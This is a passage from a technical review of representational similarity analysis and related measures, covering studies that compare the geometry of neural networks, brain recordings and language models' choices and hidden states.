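Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found this pattern in trained networks (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). A network that did both tasks appeared very similar to one that did only the easy task and very different from one that did only the hard task. Networks trained on several hard tasks were also less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. The researchers then compared networks that each learned two features of varying difficulty. RSA should have given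 the highest scores to networks trained on the same pair of tasks, but the difficulty of the features distorted the results.

The researchers identified two main causes. One is that networks learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard task first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways that discard different information. To compute exclusive-or, for example, it can draw the intermediate boundaries between inputs in different places. Two networks may therefore represent the same complex feature differently, whereas the natural ways of representing a simple feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

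This also affects how researchers should interpret a noise ceiling based on agreement between people. If people represent a complex feature in different ways, their RDMs will differ, and those differences will count as noise in the ceiling. A model that computes only the simple features could then reach the ceiling. In the experiment with several tasks, the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks, but they matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched one another.

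Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in several kinds of network and with measures less directly tied to variance, such as cosine similarity. Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't necessarily help, because many directions have no effect on the output. The researchers don't dismiss RSA, since the network that did both tasks resembled the easy-task network because the two shared a computation. They don't know whether brains have the same bias.

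### Reorganising the units

Two networks can represent the same information with the same distances but distribute it differently among their units. Suppose one network has the animal unit and the size unit from the earlier examples, with responses a and s, and a second network has units that respond with (a + s)/√2 and (a − s)/√2. Every distance between items is the same in both networks, since the change only rotates and reflects the points. But the first network has a separate unit for each property, while both units in the second respond to a mixture of the two.

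In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether common similarity measures would detect such a reorganisation. They reversed the usual arrangement by treating each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the items, so units that respond alike are close together. In recordings from the retina, the points form clusters that correspond to known cell types, while in the primary visual cortex of mice they form a continuous spread.

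The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding a second objective that grouped the units by the digit each responded to most strongly. For a unit i and another unit p with the same preferred digit, it minimises

−log[exp(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ)]

where zᵢ is the list of unit i's responses to a batch of images, scaled to a length of 1. The sum runs over all other units j, and τ is 0.07. The objective averages this quantity over all such pairs, so training makes units with the same preferred digit respond more alike. A setting called λ controls its strength.

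The table compares 20 ordinary networks (λ = 0) with 20 clustered ones (λ = 10). The first four rows show similarity to ordinary networks. Procrustes R² measures how well one set of item representations fits another after rotation. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity compares how the units are arranged.

| | Ordinary | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
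| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that contribute to different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of units with the same preferred digit to connect, second convolutional layer | 0.277 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first three measures did not differ significantly between the groups, but the other four did. The clustered networks used more separate pathways for different digits, according to an attribution method that estimates how much each unit contributes to an answer. They were also less accurate on blurred digits, which neither group had seen in training. This difference in behaviour was small and not significant at any one of the three strongest levels of blur.

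RSA was somewhat sensitive to the change. At λ = 50, its score fell to 0.897, below the level typical of ordinary networks, although accuracy on normal digits was still about 98%. The drop in Gromov–Wasserstein similarity is unsurprising, because the added objective directly changes what this measure compares. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the objective changed both the sharpness of the units' responses and their connections at once, and that nobody has yet tested their measure against known circuit differences between models and brains.

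They also selected small groups of neurons from recordings of the retina and visual cortex, and compared each group with the full population. RSA and CKA scores were close to the maximum whether the neurons came from across the whole population or from a few clusters. This is weaker evidence about comparisons between two systems, because each group was part of the population it was compared with. One measure, the accuracy of classifying each stimulus by its nearest neighbours, did sometimes detect the difference, and fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in one data set.

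### Whether RSA was meant to show mechanism

Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that RSA, CKA and Procrustes measures were "never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence". They also credit earlier work with showing that these measures concern what a readout can extract from a population. The developers of RSA describe it similarly. Schütt and colleagues explain that an RDM leaves out the roles of individual neurons and, if the noise is equal in all directions, captures the information available to any linear readout. By this standard, the colour and shape detectors do match on the first set of four items, because a readout could sort those items equally well from either.

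A close match can be good evidence of this more limited kind of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared representations using measures other than RSA. As representational similarity approached 1, two representations almost certainly supported nearly the same accuracy on a task, though representations with low similarity often supported equal accuracy too. A result like this covers only the kind of data tested, so it doesn't guarantee that the detectors will still agree when shown a blue circle.

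Researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions about mechanism from RSA. Dujmović and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Cichy and colleagues, which inferred from matching RDMs that the demands of categorising objects produce the hierarchy of representations in human vision. Dujmović and colleagues accept that many authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar geometry, but think the phrase encourages readers to assume a similar mechanism. The philosopher Bojana Grujičić makes a related objection in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), arguing that RSA leaves open whether a network uses the same mechanism as the brain.

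One could also answer, in the tradition of Churchland, that a representation's content consists of its relations to other representations. Two systems with matching geometry would then have matching representations by definition. In an earlier version of their paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), Dujmović and colleagues said their results posed no problem for this view. They later added that anyone who holds it must still explain why the match depends on which items are compared. On this view, the colour and shape detectors would share their representations of the first four items but not of the second four.

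The earlier version also suggests using RSA to reject models rather than select them, because a model with the correct mechanism must reproduce the system's RDM. This is reasonable if the model is supposed to copy the system exactly. But a low score doesn't show that two systems use different features, since networks that compute the same function from the same features can have different RDMs.

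## How the items and the measure decide the score

A correlation between RDMs depends on the items compared, as with the colour and shape detectors, so a score of 0.9 means little without knowing which items were used. The score also depends on the measure, and RSA is only one of several ways to compare the same patterns.

### When categories dominate the matrix

Suppose we show two systems three animals and three vehicles. In cells with two numbers, the first is the distance in system A and the second is the distance in system B. A single number is the distance in both systems.

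| | Dog | Horse | Car | Bus | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 2 / 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Dog** | | 4 / 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Horse** | | | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Car** | | | | 2 / 4 | 3 |
| **Bus** | | | | | 4 / 2 |

Among the animals, the cat and dog are the closest pair in A and the most distant pair in B, and the three distances correlate at −1 between the two systems. The same is true of the vehicles. Yet the full matrices have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.85, because both systems put the animals far from the vehicles.

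When two matrices have the same amount of each kind of variation, as these do, the Pearson correlation is

r = (G + r_w W) / (G + W)

Here G is the variation due to the difference between the average within-category distance and the average between-category distance. W is the remaining variation, and r_w is how well the systems agree on it. In the example, G is 176.4, W is 4 and r_w is −1. If the animals were 5 units from the vehicles instead of 10, G would fall to 14.4 and the correlation to 0.57, with no change in how either system arranges the animals.

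Odd-one-out choices have the same weakness. Six items give 20 triplets, and 18 of them contain both animals and vehicles. The two systems agree on all 18 and disagree on the all-animal and all-vehicle triplets, so they make the same choice 90% of the time.

### Networks trained on a few broad labels

A network that has learned little beyond broad categories might still match a matrix well if those categories dominate it. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from random weights to sort ImageNet photographs into very few classes. To define the classes, they took the photographs' representations in an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the directions along which these varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along one direction gave two classes, adding a second direction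 gave four, and so on up to 64. They also trained networks of the same design on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories.

Networks trained with eight classes matched or exceeded the RSA scores of the 1,000-class networks in the high-level visual cortex of people and monkeys. On the similarity matrix inferred from the THINGS choices, the eight-class networks scored clearly higher than the 1,000-class ones. The version with labels from CLIP also scored higher than every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP itself. Networks that saw only 10,000 photographs with coarse labels outscored a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

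The labels had to be meaningful. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by raw pixel values, the trained networks matched visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. But eight classes defined by hand worked well on the THINGS matrix. These classes combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor.

The THINGS matrix has pronounced blocks for categories such as animals, food and vehicles. So does the eight-class network's matrix, while the 1,000-class network's is more diffuse. The invented matrix above suggests that sharper blocks can raise the score without any better agreement inside them. This interpretation is less ambitious than Mehta and Bonner's conclusion that human-like representations can emerge from surprisingly simple objectives.

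To check whether the advantage was widespread, Mehta and Bonner scored each object separately. The eight-class network did better for 82% of the objects, and its average was better in all ten broad categories. However, each object's score is based on its distances to all the others. Only 205 of the 1,854 objects are living things, so about 11% of a cat's distances are to other living things. Correlating only the distances within each category would show whether the coarse labels also improved how objects are arranged within a category.

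The result also bears on the argument that hard tasks force networks to converge, since choosing among eight classes seems easier than choosing among 1,000. RSA's sensitivity to scale and duplication doesn't fully explain the result. When linear regression was used instead, networks trained on eight classes predicted high-level visual cortex nearly as well as those trained on 1,000, and networks trained on 32 did equally well. Yamins and Nayebi could reply that sorting every kind of photograph into eight meaningful groups still requires a lot of recognition, so the task may be hard in their sense.

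### Vowels as a test with a known answer

Researchers usually can't tell which choice of items gives the right answer, because they don't know the correct geometry. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, looked for a case where the correct geometry is known. Phoneticians can place each vowel on a two-dimensional map using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which roughly track the tongue's height and how far back it is. The map comes directly from the sound recordings, so its distances provide a reference RDM that doesn't depend on any of the networks under test.

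They used recordings in 15 languages, which have between 5 vowel categories (Spanish) and 28 (English). For each of 27 representations, they averaged the patterns for each vowel, computed the distances between vowels, and took the Spearman correlation with the distances on the map. These are median scores across the languages:

| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio networks | 0.90 |
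| Simple spectral features, computed without learning | 0.85 |
| Networks trained to compress audio | 0.84 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A network trained on images | 0.33 |

Simple features reach a score of 0.85 without any training, and untrained networks get more than halfway to a perfect score. The advantage of trained networks over simple features, which is what a researcher would want to measure, is only about 0.05.

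Khaous and Wisniewski then asked how much this advantage depends on which vowels are compared. For each of several set sizes, they drew 500 random sets of English vowels and compared HuBERT, a speech network trained without labels, with standard spectral features.

| Vowels in the set | Average gap between the two scores | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
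| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – |

The number of vowels hardly affected the average gap. But two researchers who each picked five vowels would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap of 0.0545 they were trying to measure. Requiring the sets to be about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the standard deviation of the gap by only 22% for five-vowel sets. Statistics on how well a set covered the map explained about a tenth of the variation, so a researcher can't easily spot a misleading set in advance.

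The headline figure applies to small sets. Five vowels give only ten distances. With 20 vowels, the standard deviation was less than half the average gap. But some of that improvement comes from overlap between the sets, because any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 vowels share at least 12. Sets of 20 photographs drawn from thousands would overlap much less and could vary more.

The score also depends on how finely researchers divide the items. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03. The lead of a strong speech network over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Coarse categories therefore made weak models look better, perhaps because even a weak model captures the largest distinctions.

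Two other routine decisions also noticeably affected the scores. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their resonances are hard to measure. In Polish, the simple features led by 0.047 with all the recordings included, but by only 0.002 when vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds were excluded. Researchers also tend to report a deep network's best layer, which gives it up to 25 chances to score well, while a simple feature gets one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounts for 46% of the trained networks' margin.

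### Which conclusions about vowels were stable

Rankings of the models were more stable than the gaps between them. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked all 27 representations on two different vowel sets at a time and correlated the two rankings. With 14 vowels per set, the correlation was 0.93, or 0.84 when they left out the untrained networks and other controls. With five vowels, it fell to 0.54, or 0.31 without the controls. Rankings of languages were much less stable. Changing either the cutoff for short vowels or the type of distance produced language rankings that correlated with the original ones at 0.43 to 0.79.

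A researcher could therefore reasonably use a medium-sized set of vowels to judge which models recover the acoustic map best, but not which languages the models represent best. The results on vowel sets come from English alone, because no other language in the study had enough vowels. The effects may differ in size for pictures or brain recordings, but every measure that starts from a fixed set of items depends on how someone chose that set.

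### Four ways to compare the same patterns

Researchers use more than 30 measures of representational similarity, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. Besides RSA, three common ones are linear CKA, Procrustes distance and linear regression. Let X and Y be the patterns of two systems, with one row per item and each unit's average subtracted. Linear CKA compares the tables of dot products between items, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ:

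CKA = tr(KL) / √[tr(K²) · tr(L²)]

In this formula, tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Procrustes distance rescales both sets of points to the same overall size, then finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

d = min ‖X − YQ‖

The measures give very different scores to the two networks described earlier that have identical outputs, A with nine copies of the animal unit and B with nine copies of the size unit:

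| Measure | What it does | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Correlates the distances between items (squared here) | −0.32 |
| Linear CKA | Compares the dot products between items | 0.22 |
| Procrustes similarity, 1 − d | Rotates one set of points onto the other and measures what is left over | 0.11 |
| Linear regression | Predicts each unit in one system from a weighted sum of the units in the other | 1 |

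Regression gives a perfect score because its weights can undo the duplication. The other three measures ignore rotations but are sensitive to changes in how much each feature contributes. All four scores are correct, because the networks detect the same properties but arrange the items differently. Regression is the better measure here for comparing which features two networks share, but not for comparing their geometry.

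CKA can also produce spurious similarity when there are far fewer items than units, as *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

### How often the measures disagree

In 2024, Soni and colleagues scored a large collection of networks with several measures. Yamins and Nayebi report that the scores correlated at 0.73 for RSA and regression, 0.67 for CKA and regression, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. A correlation of 0.64 means that one measure accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other, so the top-scoring network could easily differ between them. Surprisingly, RSA and CKA agreed least, even though one version of RSA is identical to linear CKA. But most RSA studies use other distances and a rank correlation.

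The measures agreed more closely in the vowel study, where RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. Much of the agreement came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks, just as a few category differences can account for most of a correlation between RDMs.

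One way to choose among measures is to ask which of them best predicts how networks behave. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision networks on 20 sets of images. They trained a linear readout on each network and measured how similar each pair of networks was in its answers and errors. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with the internal similarities under each measure:

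| Measure | Correlation with similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |

Measures of behaviour agreed with one another better (average correlation 0.85) than measures of representation did (0.58). Bo and colleagues recommend measures that preserve the overall geometry, because regression is flexible enough to find a good fit between a trained network and an untrained one.

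Their collection included networks with random weights, the basis of the objection by Yamins and Nayebi described earlier. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks far better than regression did, and the behavioural measures also separated them well, so part of Procrustes's lead may reflect this one large difference. Repeating the analysis with only trained networks would show whether Procrustes also tracks the smaller differences between them. The study measured the behaviour of networks with linear readouts, so the ranking doesn't show which measure best predicts human choices.

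In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested what a high score guarantees. They adjusted artificial data to maximise their similarity to brain recordings under each measure. The data could score highly on CKA and some forms of regression without encoding the variables that the task required in the way the recordings did. As the data were adjusted, they first reproduced the direction in which the brain activity varied most. The researchers found no threshold for a good score that applied across measures and data sets.

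The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Earlier studies with the Brain-Score benchmark found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score higher, at least up to a point. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) found the opposite trend in 43 networks.

For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, one study found the direction in each system's activity (a monkey's or a network's) that best separated the two. An image's position along that direction shows how strongly the activity favours one category over the other. The study then correlated these positions between systems, separately within each category, so the obvious difference between cars and planes didn't contribute. The positions correlated at 0.57 between two monkeys, but at only 0.29 on average between networks and monkeys.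 The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the lower its correlation with the monkeys (ρ = −0.70). Accurate networks may thus predict neural responses well overall while matching monkeys less closely on which cars look most like planes.

### How close a match between large models is

Requiring a closer match can also change the answer. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how precise this convergence is by comparing 12 language models with 17 vision networks (204 pairs) on 1,024 images and their captions.

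They began by finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counting how many were the same. After correction for chance, all 204 pairs shared more neighbours than expected, and larger models generally shared more. The researchers then gave less weight to a shared neighbour if the models disagreed about its distance:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two models, rescaled to be comparable. A smaller τ requires closer agreement. The models kept 85.6% of their original agreement score at τ = 1, 39.2% at τ = 0.1, and 5.8% at τ = 0.01.

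You and colleagues point out that some decline is unavoidable, because a smaller τ penalises the same mismatch more heavily. If every pair of distances differed by 10%, the weights would be 0.91, 0.39 and less than 0.0001. The first two are close to the observed shares, so the results are compatible with fairly modest differences in distance. Agreement on neighbours' distances remained above chance in all 204 pairs, even at τ = 0.001.

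The stronger evidence against a shared geometry is that the advantage of larger models faded as τ fell. Larger models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but much less in how far apart those neighbours were. The pattern extended beyond close neighbours. You and colleagues repeated the analysis with the shortest network of links connecting all the items, which also captures how distant groups are joined, and agreement fell at nearly the same rate.

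Two models that share neighbours could make the same odd-one-out choice when a triplet contains two neighbours and an unrelated item, even if the models' distances differ. But with ten neighbours per item among 1,024 items, only about 3–6% of random triplets contain a neighbouring pair. In the rest, the choice depends on distances between items that aren't neighbours, which the count of shared neighbours doesn't measure.

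## Choices and hidden states in language models

Researchers usually compute a vision network's odd-one-out choices from the distances between its internal representations. A language model can answer in words, as a person does. If its weights are public, researchers can also read its internal activity for the same items. They can then check how well the model's choices reveal its internal geometry, which is much harder to do with people.

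In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) treat prompting a model and measuring its internal similarities as two different hypotheses about how a model relates to human behaviour. They warn that a strong match under one hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another.

### Building both matrices for one model

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of eight language models with their internal activity. Each model had 7 to 14 billion weights and was trained to follow instructions. The models completed more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks, using 5,000 common English nouns.

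In the forced-choice task, a model receives a cue word and up to 16 other words, and picks the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, the cue appears once with each of the other 4,999 words. In the free-association task, the model receives only the cue and lists five associated words. It does this 126 times per cue, with some randomness in its answers.

Each task produces a table of counts, with a row for every cue and a column for every response. Some responses are common for all cues, so the researchers reduce their influence by replacing each count with

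max(0, log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))])

Here P(i, j) is the share of all responses in which the model picked word j for cue i, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall shares of that cue and that response. The similarity of two cues is the cosine of their rows. Suppose a model picks "pet", "fur" and "leash" for "dog", but only "pet" and "fur" for "cat". Without the reweighting, the cosine is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. The cues count as similar because the model picks some of the same words for both, even if it never picks "cat" for "dog".

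The other matrix comes from inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. In these models, the vectors have 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. For each layer, the researchers took the vector e for every noun and computed

S(i, j) = cos(eᵢ − μ, eⱼ − μ)

where μ is the average vector of all the nouns. They subtracted it because hidden states tend to point in similar directions, which would make unrelated words look alike.

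A word's hidden state also depends on the text before it, so Schiekiera and colleagues used four contexts. One was a set of 50 ordinary sentences, whose vectors they averaged. Another was a question about the word's meaning, and the other two were the instructions for the two tasks. The models have 28 to 42 layers, so each has 112 to 168 hidden-state matrices, and a researcher could call any of them the model's geometry.

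### How closely the choices match the hidden states

The table shows the Pearson correlation between a model's hidden-state matrices and five other matrices, averaged across all models, layers and contexts. FastText is an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, and BERT is an early language model.

| Compared with | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 |
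| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choices matched the hidden states much better than free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the responses to different cues overlap. A cue produced about 22 different words in free association, compared with about 610 in forced choice, so two cues often had few associations in common. Compressing the free-association table into fewer dimensions, which reduces the effect of rare responses, improved its match with the hidden states. Free associations may therefore depend on the same representations but measure them less efficiently.

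The match also varied with layer and context. On average, the match with forced choices peaked about 30% of the way through the network for the question and both sets of instructions, which drew attention to the word itself, and about 72% of the way through for the ordinary sentences. The correlation averaged over all layers was 0.35 for the sentences, 0.43 for the question and 0.46 for either set of instructions. For individual models, it ranged from 0.08 (Qwen2.5, with sentences) to 0.55 (Gemma 2, with the forced-choice instructions). A researcher who tested only one model in one context could therefore conclude that choices are almost unrelated to geometry or that the two are substantially related.

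To test whether choices could predict similarities for new words, the researchers fitted a regression to pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs from the rest. With FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states as predictors, the regression explained 56.9% of the variance in a model's hidden-state similarities. Adding the model's own behaviour raised this to 58.7%, almost entirely because of the forced choices. The gain was small on average but reached 15.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 with ordinary sentences.

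The choices were also specific to each model. A classifier identified which of the eight models had made a set of forced choices 99.96% of the time, using only the similarities those choices implied between one cue and 1,000 others. Its accuracy was 58.7% with free associations, and chance was 12.5%. But the classifier could have identified models by their answering habits as well as by their geometry.

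### What the choices leave undetermined

A correlation of 0.43 leaves room for very different geometries. Suppose two systems make identical choices, and the matrix of those choices correlates at 0.43 with each system's internal matrix. The correlation between the two internal matrices must then lie in the range

0.43² ± (1 − 0.43²)

which runs from −0.63 to 1. The choices alone would be compatible with closely matching geometries or with strongly opposed ones.

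In practice, the models' geometries were much more alike than this argument guarantees. The other models' hidden states predicted a model's geometry better than its own choices did. Someone estimating the geometry of a model with secret weights might therefore do better to examine the hidden states of several public models than to collect the secret model's choices. This probably works because the eight models have similar designs and learned from similar text, so it may not extend to a system as different as a person.

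Some of the mismatch is probably measurement error. Each candidate appeared only once per cue, alongside randomly selected competitors. A model might pick "leash" for "dog" but not for "cat" because the set for "cat" contained two better words. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how they built these sets. Repeating the task with new sets would show how reliable the choice matrix is, and so how high the correlation could have been.

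The two matrices also describe different moments. The researchers read the hidden states at the cue word, in text that didn't include the candidates. A model makes its choice after reading the candidates, and later computations may use only some of the information about the cue. Because their results are only correlations, the researchers suggest altering particular hidden states and checking whether the choices change, which would show which parts the model uses.

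### Dimensions inferred from two multimodal models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with models whose hidden states they couldn't inspect. Their study, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the same 4.7 million THINGS triplets that people had answered. Gemini received photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5, which couldn't process images, received descriptions of the objects. They then fitted SPoSE to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions to match the number found for people.

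| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The dimensions were mostly easy to name, and many resembled human ones, such as "animal-related" and "food-related". But a correlation threshold of 0.4 is lenient, since two dimensions that just meet it share only 16% of their variance. The models lacked some human dimensions for colour, such as "red" and "black", and divided some categories more finely, for example into livestock and wild animals. People relied more on visual properties than either model did, whereas in the earlier comparison they relied on them less than VGG-16 did. Whether human judgments look mainly visual or mainly semantic therefore depends partly on the comparison model.

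All these results concern choices. Du and colleagues examined internal states only in models with public weights, including Llama 3.1, which reads text, and Qwen2-VL, which also processes images. For 48 objects, they built one matrix from each model's choices and another from the cosine distances between its internal features:

| Matrices compared | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choices and its own features | 0.55 | 0.38 |
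| Model's choices and human choices | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Model's features and human choices | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's choices were much closer to human choices than to its own features. It therefore looks quite human-like by one measure and much less so by the other, which is a clear case of the problem Shah and colleagues describe. The difference may arise partly because the researchers took the features from the last layer of the image-processing component, before the language model that produces the answer. Matrices from the later layers would show whether the human-like similarities appear there or only in the final choice.

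Du and colleagues take these results as support for using choices to study models whose features are inaccessible. Correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 are weak support if the aim is to recover the features' geometry. The method is more convincing as a way to summarise and predict a model's choices.

### What the brain comparison measured

Du and colleagues also report strong alignment between the model dimensions and activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The fMRI data came from four people who viewed about 1,000 photographs of natural scenes. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini had made no choices about these photographs, so the researchers had to estimate each photograph's values on the 66 dimensions.

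They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to estimate the dimensions for the new photographs. They fitted a regression on the THINGS objects that predicted each dimension from CLIP's image and text features, then applied it to the photographs. They built a matrix from the predicted values and compared it with local patterns of activity throughout the cortex, a procedure called searchlight RSA. The ChatGPT-3.5 dimensions scored about 60% as high as those derived from human choices, and the Gemini dimensions about 85%.

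In effect, this comparison tests a linear transformation of CLIP's features fitted to the model's choices, much like the linear probes described earlier. It doesn't use the hidden states of either model. The human and Gemini dimensions matched these brain regions better than dimensions derived from CLIP's own distances did, so the choices added information about which of CLIP's features to emphasise. But many different arrangements inside Gemini are compatible with this result.

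By contrast, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the representations that language models form while inferring concepts from a prompt. It reports that these representations predict human judgments and align closely with brain activity. These findings are more direct evidence about a language model's internal states than dimensions inferred from its choices.

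### Training a model to explain human choices

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, some of the same researchers later introduced CogAlign, a method for training multimodal models on reasons as well as choices. They started with the 66 dimensions derived from human choices. For each triplet, they removed dimensions one at a time, as Mahner and colleagues had, and treated the one that mattered most as the reason for the human choice. They had a language model write an explanation based on this dimension, then trained other models to produce the explanation followed by the choice.

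The reasons are therefore inferred from people's choices, not from reports of what they were thinking. Another model reviewed a sample of the explanations and judged 93% faithful to the assigned dimension but only 55% free of forced associations.

The table shows how often three sizes of Qwen3-VL agreed with human choices on 453,642 new triplets. The noise ceiling was 68.7%.

| Model size | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | After CogAlign training |
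|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The explanations seem to help. Training Qwen2.5-VL on choices alone barely changed its accuracy (from 56.6% to 56.2%), while CogAlign raised it to 59.3%.

The researchers also report a score for what they call behavioural representational geometry. They took all the triplets from a set of 48 objects, counted how often the model grouped each pair, and correlated the counts with those from people. CogAlign raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL. The score depends only on the model's answers, so two models that gave the same answers would get the same score even if their hidden states differed. It differs slightly from accuracy, because adding up many choices can reveal a common pattern even if individual answers often differ. But a change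 in how the model turns its representations into answers could be enough to raise the score. Asking for written reasoning changes many of the answers without changing any weights.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* also compares hidden states with brain activity in a separate analysis. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL to describe photographs that four people had seen in a scanner. They recorded the hidden state at the marker that ends each image, built an RDM from the last four layers, and compared it with local brain activity. After CogAlign training, the match improved in all four people, mainly in high-level visual regions. Using only the last layer or only the one before it gave a similar pattern.

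This is evidence that training changed the hidden states in a human-like direction, but the size of the change is hard to judge. The brain maps show differences between the trained and original models, and the researchers replaced every negative difference with a value close to zero. They say the negative differences were tiny and due to computational noise, but readers can't check this from the maps. The cause is also uncertain, because only 26% of the training examples were odd-one-out triplets and the rest were general tasks, such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. Running the same brain comparison on a model trained only on the general tasks would show how much the human choices contributed.

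### A perceptual space built from ratings

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of rocks from 1 to 9. Their 360 photographs covered 30 types of rock and gave 64,620 pairs. They applied multidimensional scaling to each model's ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated this space and stretched its axes to fit a space based on human ratings.

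The positions of the rocks in GPT-4o's space correlated with those in the human space at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but at only 0.32 for the red–green dimension. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions before fitting it, the red–green correlation rose to 0.80. These correlations show that the two spaces share dimensions, but not that their distances match, because stretching an axis changes the distances but not the correlations.

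A second test did use the distances. The researchers predicted how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories by putting each space into Nosofsky's model of categorisation. In this model, people will probably place a rock in the category whose known examples are nearest. GPT-4o's space explained 89.5% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 83.5% for the space from human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared (92.8% against 92.1%) when the researchers added five more rated dimensions and let all the dimensions' weights vary.

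Sanders and colleagues inferred the spaces of GPT-4o and the other vision-language models entirely from ratings, although they describe their method as a probe of "internal geometry". For CLIP and an image classifier, they used distances between internal features instead, and these matched the human dimensions less well. The difference might come from the models or from the measurement method. Sanders and colleagues propose that a model rating two rocks together can compare them in ways that distances between separately processed images don't capture. If so, the ratings depend on more than the distances between the model's internal representations of individual rocks.

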